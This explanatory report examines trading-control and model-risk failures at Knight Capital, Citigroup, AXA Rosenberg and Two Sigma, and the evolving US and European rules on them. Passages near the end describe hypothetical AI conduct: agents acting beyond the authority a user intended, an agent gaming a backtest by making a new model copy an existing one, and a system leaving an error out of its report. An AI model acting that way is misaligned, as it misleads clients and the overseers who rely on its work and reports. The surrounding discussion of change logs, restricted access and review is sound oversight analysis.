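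Knight's unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account passed its $2 million limit within the first second. If Knight had connected the limit to SMARS, the accident would have been too small for anyone outside the firm to notice. But a hard limit of $2 million might also have stopped legitimate trading fairly often because the account held a variety of positions, so Knight would probably have needed a separate account for unmatched trades or a higher limit.

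### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. If the loss grew steadily, halting trading after t minutes would have limited it to 460 × t/45 million dollars.

The steady rate is a simplification, because Knight's own orders pushed prices up where it was buying and down where it was selling, so each extra share made the whole position more expensive to unwind. If the price moved against Knight in proportion to the size of its position, the loss would have grown with the square of time, or 460 × (t/45)². The table shows both versions, along with the unwanted positions Knight would have held at each point if they had built up at the average rate.

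| Trading stops at | Unwanted positions | Saved, steady loss | Saved, accelerating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | $0.7 billion | $409 million | $454 million |
| Minute 10 | $1.5 billion | $358 million | $437 million |
| Minute 20 | $3.0 billion | $256 million | $369 million |

The failed repair also suggests that the loss accelerated, because it activated Power Peg on more servers. Prices are often volatile just after the market opens, though, so the first minutes may have been unusually costly. The true savings could fall outside both columns, but even a stop at minute 20 would very likely have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars.

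A person with a kill switch could have stopped the trading at any of these points. An automatic exposure limit would have stopped it when the positions reached a set size, which for a limit of $700 million would have been roughly minute 5. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only $350 million, so a limit on net exposure might never have tripped. The limit has to add the value of the purchases to the value of the short sales, and include orders still waiting in the market. With either tool, Knight would still have had to sell or buy back the shares in whatever positions had accumulated.

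Exchange-level pauses were a poor substitute, because much of Knight's trading took place without a sharp move in price.

### Why people took 45 minutes

SMARS was making about 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to check, but people could see that something was wrong without checking them, and 45 minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a server. No one could have reacted fast enough to keep the loss to a few thousand dollars, but human reaction time does not explain a loss of $460 million.

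Knight was slow to stop the fault because its staff tried to diagnose it first. The firm had no procedures to guide them through a serious incident, and it relied mainly on its technology team to solve the problem in a live market. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an engineer would have had to decide to shut down a program that handled 1% or more of American share trading, while customers waited for their orders and the cause was still uncertain.

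A rough calculation shows why it was better to stop trading before investigating. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown would cost Knight $2 million in lost business and compensation, and one more minute of investigation would settle whether the fault was real. If the fault is real, that minute costs $10.2 million. Shutting down at once is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2/12.2, or about one in six. Few people can do this calculation calmly in a crisis, so it makes sense for a firm to choose the threshold beforehand and authorise whoever is on duty to act on it.

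The SEC pointed out that a check by a second technician could have caught the missing installation. A simple program that compared the software on all eight servers could have caught it too. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and deleting the code in 2003 would have removed the danger. Each of these steps would have taken little effort, but it is easier to identify them after the accident than to know beforehand which of many routine precautions will matter. A limit on exposure can contain losses even from faults that nobody predicted.

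Rehearsing the repair might have exposed the problem. If engineers had removed the new code from a test system and then sent it a flagged order, they would have seen Power Peg start up. Knight did rehearse for some emergencies, and in October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data to generate quotes when the market opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders, as one did ten months later.

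The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its limits and its plans for handling incidents. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so other brokers stood to lose more from a similar accident than from the penalty.

The rule does not mention kill switches, which European rules on algorithmic trading explicitly require. But the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists such controls among the lessons for other brokers.

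### Does the rule suit systems that adapt?

SMARS was deterministic, so the same order on the same server would produce the same behaviour every time. A test in 2005 would have shown Knight how Power Peg would behave in 2012. Past tests are a less reliable guide to a model that keeps learning from new data, or to an AI agent, whose steps can vary from run to run. An annual review of such a system can be out of date within weeks. Limits based on a firm's past orders can also become unsuitable once the system changes how it trades.

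Mistaken orders are harder to detect when an AI agent places them. At Knight, a customer had asked for a certain number of shares and SMARS bought more, so a program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have caught the fault. When an agent is told to "reduce the portfolio's risk", there is no such number to check its orders against. It might sell half the shares for a good reason or because it misread a news article, and the orders would look the same. FINRA's list of agent risks includes acting beyond the authority a user intended and reasoning through so many steps that the result is hard to trace.

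An exposure limit applies regardless of how the orders were chosen. If a broker caps total positions at $100 million and a system already holds $95 million, the control blocks an order for another $10 million whether it came from a formula, an AI agent or a human trader. FINRA similarly intends its rules to be technologically neutral, and they apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker must still enforce a customer's credit limit when that customer uses an AI agent.

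This reply is convincing for limits on credit and capital, if the system cannot change its own limit or trade through an account the limit does not cover. It works less well for other kinds of harm. Suppose a system with a $10 million limit buys $10 million of shares, sells them at a loss of 0.1%, and does this 200 times in a day. It loses $2 million without exceeding the limit. Catching this requires a limit on losses, like the one Knight had for a single trading group. Exposure limits also can't show whether trades suit the customer or manipulate the market. So a broker can apply the rule's financial limits to adaptive systems almost unchanged, but it needs to test more than once a year and have a better way to recognise mistakes. FINRA suggests that firms consider human approval at certain points, records of what an agent did, and restrictions on its actions, but it does not require any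 particular measure.

### Enforcement and proposed changes in 2025 and 2026

Brokers still make some of the mistakes that Knight made. In its December 2025 report, FINRA describes firms that set unreasonable capital limits, failed to ensure that temporary increases expired, or relied on separate controls without looking at the total. Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction.

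A case against TD Securities shows that such gaps can last for years. The firm agreed to pay $85,000 to the exchange Nasdaq Texas over weak pre-trade controls between November 2021 and April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. For most of that period, the case concerned Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, the price control for shares above $50 allowed orders priced up to 5% away from the reference price, while the exchange's guideline for clearly mistaken trades was 3%. With a reference price of $100, an order to buy at $104 would have passed the firm's check, even though the exchange might later have treated the trade as an error. The control also missed orders that Cowen's clients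 had amended electronically.

Some of the firm's controls were soft blocks, which hold an order until a trader decides whether to release it. Until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing these overrides. Without one, a supervisor can't tell whether traders are reading the warnings. The fine comes to about $19,000 per year of violations, hardly enough to pay for better controls.

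The exchange operator Cboe also lists a settlement with UBS Securities, dated 5 August 2026, that cites the market access rule.

The SEC has proposed only minor changes to the market access rule itself. On 11 June 2026 it proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, which requires trading venues to have procedures against executing orders at worse prices than those quoted elsewhere. It also proposed ending a requirement that exchanges discourage crossed markets, in which the highest bid exceeds the lowest asking price. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) mentions conforming changes to related provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), these include the market access rule because its text refers to the trade-through rule. The public had until 17 August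 to comment, as Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) notes.

Conforming changes would leave the required limits on credit and capital in place. The proposal could still affect price checks indirectly, because many brokers compare an order's price with the best quotes in the national market, as Knight did. If crossed quotes became more common, those brokers might have to choose a different reference price.

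## Citigroup's mistaken sale in May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. The case involved no AI, and the software mostly worked as its designers intended. The main accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), which record Citigroup's settlements with Britain's two financial regulators.

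### A correct number in the wrong field

A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World share index. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling the European shares in the index. A spreadsheet tool that could work out the list of shares was unavailable, and the trader entered the sale directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

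PTE had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of index units, and a trader could fill in either. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the quantity field. One unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the basket was more than 7,000 times too large.

A second fault hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, which PTE calculated by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead, and the field read −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Leaving the field blank would have been much safer. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader looked only at the one showing −58,000,000.

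### 711 warnings and one button

PTE's pre-trade controls were soft blocks, which display a warning that the trader can override, and hard blocks, which reject the order. The hard blocks applied to any order for a single company's stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The soft blocks had lower thresholds, including $50 million for a single order, 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket.

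At 8:56 a.m. PTE displayed 711 warnings as a single list in a pop-up window. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll. Reading the whole list at three seconds a line would have taken more than half an hour. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the first, which dismissed every soft warning at once.

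The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list, and it included no figure because the missing price feed had disabled that calculation too. But the 18 visible lines were probably enough to reveal the error. The average order in a $58 million basket of 349 shares is about $166,000, so a warning that even one order exceeded $50 million should have looked absurd to anyone who read it.

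PTE then displayed a short final confirmation window showing the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Alert overload, in which people get so many warnings that they stop reading them, explains these clicks better than inexperience does. The PRA described an "experienced trader", according to Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures*. In November 2020 another trader on the desk had closed the same kind of pop-up without recognising a real problem, and told the firm that the pop-up appeared often because of market-data and price-limit issues.

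Suppose a trader sees 20 such windows a day, or 5,000 a year, and makes one serious mistake every two years. Clicking "override" is then the right response 9,999 times out of 10,000. A trader who always clicks it saves a great deal of time and almost never suffers for it, so telling traders to be more careful is unlikely to change much. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring soft-block overrides in PTE. Monitoring them would have been one way to find out how often traders dismissed the warnings.

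### What reached the market

PTE's hard blocks removed more than half of the basket by value. The rest went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which had its own controls.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Refused by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
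| Suspended by CitiSmart after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader had chosen an execution algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with a share's usual trading volume. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute for nearly 14 minutes. It was meant to get a good price, but its slow schedule also gave people time to notice the error. An algorithm built to sell as fast as possible could have done far more damage in the same time.

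One CitiSmart control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15% from where it was when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The control suspended only eight orders. It would have suspended more at 5%, though the regulators do not estimate how many.

Within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. It recovered within minutes. The FCA says only that the sale "coincided" with the fall, but the timing suggests the sale was a major cause. The day was a public holiday in Britain, when markets usually have fewer buyers. Citigroup lost $48 million.

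### The people who were watching

Two teams were supposed to detect a problem like this as it happened. The team that normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders was on leave, and at 8:48 it had handed over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders. Eight minutes later, that desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. The monitoring software showed that they all came from one trader, but the desk did not raise the alarm. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause.

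The second team watched for disorderly trading across the firm. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, including those covering most of the orders' value. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error partly by luck, after opening a risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal. The screen should have shown a $1.075 billion exposure that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. At the average rate of selling, the firm would have sold another $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

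Understaffing was part of the problem, and one post on the monitoring team had been vacant for a year. But the alerts appeared on the right screen within seconds, and even a full team would have needed a quick way to see that all 284 concerned a single event.

### The fines and the missing controls

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The fines totalled about $78.5 million, which, unlike Knight Capital's fine, was well above the trading loss. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

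Both regulators considered a hard block on the value of the whole basket to be the most important missing control. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022, but the firm had never extended it to the London desk. A hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume would also have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup already used one in London for orders that went directly to exchanges, but not for those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms.

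Citigroup added both controls to the London desk within two weeks. It also cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price-move threshold to 5%. These changes would stop the same error, but a smaller one could still get through. If a trader entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be far below the $4 billion limit, and a typical order in it would be worth less than $2 million. A hard block has to allow the largest legitimate trade, so it catches only larger mistakes.

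The PRA looked at four years of problems, during which it had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls. In one incident in May 2021, a software bug had switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the firm sent an exchange more than a million orders at about 600 a second. The control that should have alerted staff was off, and the exchange discovered the problem. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. If the firm had sent an oversized basket through a test version of the whole chain, it might have found that PTE let through orders that CitiSmart had to suspend one at a time.

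### European and British rules on algorithmic trading

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must comply with Article 17 of the MiFID II directive. It requires them to have resilient systems, suitable limits on trading and controls that prevent mistaken orders. The details are in a technical standard known as RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes. The main duties are these:

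- **Testing.** A firm must test an algorithm before using it and after any material change, including how it works with the exchange's systems. The firm's systems must also cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months.
- **Annual self-assessment.** The risk management function reviews the algorithms, the controls and the firm's compliance, and senior managers approve the resulting report.
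- **Pre-trade controls.** These include limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages sent, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person's approval.
- **Real-time monitoring.** Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch for disorderly trading.
- **A kill function.** The firm must have a kill switch that covers all its unexecuted orders.

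Much of this resembles the American market access rule, though RTS 6 is more specific. Citigroup had limits, warnings and two monitoring teams, so a checklist of the required controls could have made the firm look reasonably safe. The failures were in the controls' thresholds and coverage and in the design of the screens. A kill function was also little use to monitoring staff who did not know their own firm was causing the fall.

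The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) suggests that this gap between having controls and understanding them is common. The FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some firms had left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them. The FCA required two of the firms to give attestations, formal statements about the improvements they had to make, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

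After the 2022 crash, EU regulators jointly reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, which led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. It advises firms to make traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details, and to alert monitoring staff when several soft blocks trigger. It also expects firms to limit both parent and child orders. Those limits might not have been enough at Citigroup, where 291 parent orders each passed PTE's hard blocks but together totaled $196 billion.

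The briefing also covers AI, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions. ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms deal with AI in their annual self-assessments, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. When firms set pre-trade limits, they should consider the risks of trading signals from neural networks and generative AI. They should also consider testing a model again after certain changes, including retraining.

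ESMA is also concerned about small adjustments that add up. Suppose a model's typical order grows by 2% with each weekly update. No single update looks important, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A firm that tests only after a big change would miss this growth, so the firm needs to compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with last week's. ESMA (2026) says it may update the briefing, which is not binding.

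### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

At Citigroup a person had to approve the basket before it was sent, and the trader approved it three times: after checking the value field, at the list of warnings and at the final confirmation. The second and third checks added very little, because the same person made all three within minutes while believing that the basket was worth $58 million. If the checks had been independent and each missed one error in ten, only one error in a thousand would have got past all three.

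The regulators found the pop-up poorly designed, and better screens would surely help human approval work. But poor design doesn't easily explain why the trader clicked "OK" on the final confirmation, which displayed a figure of $196 billion.

ESMA's idea of having traders enter order details again could work better, depending on which details they have to re-enter. If PTE had required the basket's total value in dollars, the trader would have typed 58 million, and the software could have blocked the order, which was thousands of times larger. But if PTE had required the quantity, the trader might well have typed 58 million again, and the numbers would have matched.

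The trader stopped the sale when two monitoring teams had not, so the case does not support taking people out of the process. Conditions were much better for catching a mistake at 9:07 than at 8:56, when the warnings had been an obstacle to finishing a routine task. At 9:07 the trader had opened the risk system to check something, knew roughly what the figure should be, and got it from a system that did not depend on the missing price.

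ESMA says that if an algorithm has set an order's timing, price or quantity, the firm must test the algorithm, limit its orders and monitor what it does, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes to the exchange. It rejects some firms' argument that this authorisation exempts them from the rules on algorithmic trading.

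## Hidden errors in investment models: AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

A faulty investment model can lose money for years without sending an order that looks wrong. It picks slightly worse shares, or too many of the same kind, and every trade passes the sort of size check that stopped most of Citigroup's basket. Clients see disappointing returns, but sound models produce those too. At AXA Rosenberg, a Californian fund manager, a coding error went unnoticed for two years, and then the firm's co-founder hid it. At Two Sigma, in New York, employees warned that researchers could secretly change models in live use, and the firm took more than four years to fix the problem.

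### Percentages and decimals at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a unit of the French insurer AXA, managed money for institutions using a model that made investment decisions "largely without human interaction". The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. One part of the model, the alpha model, evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. Another part, the risk model, estimated specific risk, which affects a single company, and common factor risk, which many companies share, for example because they are in the same industry or country. An optimiser balanced the results of the alpha and risk models and recommended a portfolio.

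In April 2007 AXA Rosenberg began using a new risk model. Some parts of the model sent the optimiser percentages and others sent decimals, so the optimiser had to convert the decimals before combining the figures. The two programmers who linked the model to the optimiser made a mistake that prevented this conversion. Nobody independently checked their code, and the firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error.

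As a simplified example, suppose a fund divides its money equally among 100 oil companies, each with a specific volatility of 20%, and the oil industry has a volatility of 15%. The variances (squared volatilities) of independent risks add up. Spreading the money over 100 shares cuts the specific variance from 20² = 400 to 4, but the industry variance stays at 15² = 225 because all the companies share the industry risk. The portfolio's volatility is √(4 + 225), or 15.1%. If the optimiser receives the industry volatility as 0.15 instead of 15, it calculates √(4 + 0.0225), or 2.0%.

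| Portfolio of 100 shares | True volatility | Volatility with the error |
|---|---|---|
| All in one industry | 15.1% | 2.0% |
| Spread over ten unrelated industries | 5.1% | 2.0% |

With the error, the two portfolios look equally safe, so a portfolio could end up holding only oil companies if their forecasts were slightly higher. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain that they had too much money in certain industries. The error would have been hard to spot by checking one share at a time. In the example, a single oil company has a true volatility of 25%, but the faulty calculation gives a believable 20%.

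### How the error stayed secret

In June 2009 an employee comparing the 2007 risk model with a planned replacement noticed odd results and traced them to the missing conversion. The employee wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it uncorrected until the new model was ready, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). He also said no when asked whether the chief investment officer should know.

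Few people could challenge Rosenberg. He had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the group. Only he and a "micro group" of long-serving colleagues had full access to the code, and nobody in the micro group had compliance duties.

Clients' complaints had already led a team in London to test the model. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the research staff admitted it. On 24 September the investment committee approved a change that repaired the model for American portfolios, but some members did not know about the error or that they were voting to fix it. When a director asked in October about the model's poor performance, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm had repaired the remaining portfolios by early November. Later that month an employee told the chief executive about the error.

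The firm then spent months investigating internally and taking legal advice. It told the SEC about the error on 31 March 2010, at the end of the first day of a pre-announced SEC examination. Clients found out on 15 April. The firm wrote to them that "common-factor risks were significantly underrepresented", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error*.

AXA Rosenberg's written policy for such cases required staff to report to top management any breakdown of risk controls that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The eventual loss was more than $200 million.

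### What AXA Rosenberg and its founder paid

Cornerstone Research, a consultancy hired by the firm, estimated each portfolio's extra exposure to common factors month by month and its effect on returns. It found losses of $216.8 million in 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios, an average of about $357,000 per affected portfolio. In February 2011 the firm agreed to repay the whole amount and to pay a $25 million penalty. In September Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the securities industry. The SEC (2011) announced a lifetime ban, although the order allows him to apply to return.

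These were the first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC (2012). The agency chose not to charge a senior executive who played a limited part in the concealment, argued for telling the chief executive and was the first to cooperate. The firm also settled a lawsuit by clients for $65 million (Insurance Journal, *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*, 2011). Court papers in that case date the error to January 2007, perhaps because the programmers wrote the code some months before the firm used it.

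Most of the $217 million loss probably occurred before anyone knew about the error, although the SEC's announcement about Rosenberg reads as if the secrecy had caused all of it. If the losses had built up evenly over the 29 months to September 2009, the last three months would account for about $22 million. This is a rough estimate, because the 2008 financial crisis surely made the losses uneven and some portfolios were repaired later. Failing to check the code in 2007 probably cost clients more than hiding the error did, though hiding it was the worse offence.

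### Two Sigma's open database

Two Sigma manages more than $150 billion, according to Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*. It kept the parameters of its forecasting models, the adjustable numbers that affect their predictions, in a database that some employees could change without restriction. A researcher could get a model approved and then alter it while the firm was using it to invest clients' money. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019 and warned senior management, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. The SEC (2025) announced a settlement on 16 January 2025.

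The SEC later brought a civil case against Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the agency alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had presented the models as sources of unique forecasts, but after the changes they largely copied those of other Two Sigma models.

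One parameter can be enough to do this. Suppose an existing model forecasts that share X will rise 4% and share Y will fall 2%. A new model's raw forecasts are +3% for X and −1% for Y, but much of that repeats what the existing model already predicts. To keep only the new information, the firm calculates:

new forecast = raw forecast − k × existing forecast

With k = 1, the new model forecasts −1% for X and +1% for Y. Suppose the fund invests $10 million per percentage point of forecast, buying if the forecast is positive and selling short if it is negative.

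| | Existing model | New model, k = 1 | Total, k = 1 | New model, k = 0 | Total, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share X | +$40 million | −$10 million | +$30 million | +$30 million | +$70 million |
| Share Y | −$20 million | +$10 million | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$30 million |

Changing k from 1 to 0 turns a model that partly offset the existing one into a model that makes the same bet. The position in X more than doubles. The firm would also underestimate its risk. Two independent strategies that each have a daily volatility of $10 million have a combined volatility of √(10² + 10²), or $14.1 million. If they are the same strategy, the combined volatility is $20 million.

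The change can also make the new model's author look highly skilled, because a copy of a successful model tends to be profitable too. Prosecutors say that Two Sigma paid Wu about $23 million for one year as a result of the deception (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York). They also allege that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm had discovered them.

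The changes helped some clients and hurt others. The SEC puts the harm at at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid during the investigation. The firm itself had reported about $170 million in losses and $450 million in unintended gains, some of them in funds that its own employees invest in, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). On those figures, clients as a group came out $280 million ahead, but an adviser can't offset one client's losses with another's gains. Two Sigma also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, about 55% of the harm, compared with about 12% for AXA Rosenberg.

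A grand jury indicted Wu for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and prosecutors announced the charges on 11 September 2025, the day the SEC sued. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Wu was a fugitive at the time, and neither agency appears to have announced an arrest or a trial since. No court has ruled on the allegations. In a defamation case against Two Sigma in December 2023, Wu's lawyers described their client as an "extraordinarily talented individual" whose pay reflected performance. That case ended in 2024.

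### The duties of an investment adviser

The market access rule that Knight Capital broke applies to brokers. American law treats a firm that manages other people's money as an investment adviser, subject to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in their best interests and tell them all the important facts. The Act prohibits deliberate schemes to defraud clients, which was one of the charges against Rosenberg. It also prohibits practices that have the effect of deceiving clients, even if the adviser was only negligent.

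Under the SEC's compliance rule, adopted in 2003, an adviser must also have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and must review those policies every year. An adviser with inadequate policies breaks the rule even if it has committed no other violation.

None of this mentions computer code, but the SEC applied it to AXA Rosenberg's programming in three steps. The firm had told clients that its model took account of common factor risk. If the model did not, that statement was false. The firm therefore needed procedures to make sure the model worked as described, including procedures for how staff wrote, tested and changed the code.

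AXA Rosenberg's managers hid an error that they knew was hurting clients. The SEC went further in the Two Sigma settlement, where managers knew only that somebody could tamper with the models. It still treated their failure to deal with this as a breach of fiduciary duty. Both firms settled, so no court has tested this reading of the law.

Advisers get little help working out what the duty requires in practice, because the SEC has no equivalent of the bank regulators' guidance on model risk.

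### Should funds follow the banks' guidance?

One argument for extending the guidance is that a general duty works mainly after clients have lost money. The SEC explained in 2011 that careless coding could violate the compliance rule, yet eight years later Two Sigma had not fixed a weakness it knew about. Clients can't make up for this by being vigilant, because they can't inspect the model. When AXA Rosenberg's clients noticed poor performance, the firm blamed market volatility. That explanation was believable in 2009 and may have been partly true, since the error caused only part of the poor performance.

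The argument against applying bank rules on models to investment funds starts from the purpose of bank regulation. A bank's modelling error can endanger depositors and other banks, while a fund's losses fall on investors who chose to take risks and can usually withdraw their money. This is a good reason not to regulate the quality of funds' forecasts, but it is less convincing for coding errors and tampering, which no investor agreed to.

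Cost is a more serious objection. A quantitative fund may use thousands of forecasts, some of which are useful for only a few months, and a six-week validation would use up much of the value of those short-lived forecasts. Small advisers might have nobody independent who understands the models. If every fund's validators expected the same methods, funds might also become more alike, which would encourage herding.

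Adding rules can also increase paperwork without leading to any more checking. AXA Rosenberg told clients that its investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. At Two Sigma, validating models before release might not have helped much, because the alleged tampering happened after approval.

On balance, the two cases support an independent check of the code that turns forecasts into portfolios and strict control over changes to live models. These measures are narrower than the full bank guidance, and neither requires anyone to judge the quality of a forecast. Two Sigma's repayments and penalties came to $255 million, far more than restricting access to a database would have cost.

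### When AI rewrites or retunes the model

An AI system with no intention to deceive could make the same change that the SEC alleges Wu made. Suppose a fund tells an AI agent to adjust a new model's parameters so that the model earns more in tests on past data. If the existing model is good, setting k to 0 will probably raise the new model's profits, and the agent may well discover this. The fund should reward the agent only for what the new model adds to the existing ones. A separate program should also keep comparing the models' forecasts after release.

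Funds also need a change log that the agent cannot edit. For each change, the log should record the old and new values, the reason, the test results, and who or what made and approved it. It should also let the firm rebuild the model as it stood on any past date, because otherwise it is hard to work out how much an error cost each client. The SEC had AXA Rosenberg's independent consultant review how the firm documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

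Separation of duties means that whoever writes a change cannot also approve it and put it into use. The simplest way to enforce this for an AI agent is to give it no permission to write to the live system. A second copy of the same agent would be a weak reviewer, since it might make the same mistake. People may not have time to review everything an agent proposes, so a sensible compromise is to run automatic tests on every change and have people examine the changes that would noticeably alter the portfolio. The tests should include cases with known answers. Running a test portfolio like the 100 oil companies, with a true volatility of 15.1%, would have exposed AXA Rosenberg's error.

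Employees at both firms knew about the problem long before it was fixed, so protecting people who speak up matters as much as finding errors. AXA Rosenberg had to set up an anonymous channel to a group-wide compliance committee, which might have helped the employee whom Rosenberg silenced. It would have done less at Two Sigma, where the warnings reached senior management but the firm was slow to act. Reports therefore need to reach someone outside the chain of command who can require a fix by a set date. Two Sigma also broke the SEC's whistleblower rule by making departing employees declare that they had not complained to any government agency.

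An AI system that finds the error should likewise alert the firm's risk staff directly, as well as the team that owns the model, because a manager who can tell employees to keep quiet can also tell the system to leave something out of its report.

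## American rules for model risk in banks, 2011 to 2026

Banks, unlike investment funds, have had detailed American guidance on model risk since April 2011. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the original guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC partly addressed that omission with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks.

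### What the 2011 guidance recommended

Under SR 11-7, a model was any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be subjective, so a formula that converted a loan officer's rating of a company's management from 1 to 5 into a default probability counted as a model.

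Banks were supposed to keep an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired, because nobody can validate a model they don't know about. An inventory also shows which models depend on one another. A bank may use the same default probabilities to approve loans, set interest rates and decide how much to hold in reserve, so an error in them can affect all three decisions.

Validation had three parts. Reviewers assessed conceptual soundness by examining the model's design. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they might ask why the developers chose those inputs and whether the data included a recession. Ongoing monitoring checked that the model still suited current conditions and that the bank was running it as approved, with the right data and code. Outcomes analysis compared the model's forecasts with what later happened. The guidance also called for a review at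 least once a year to decide whether the existing validation was still good enough.

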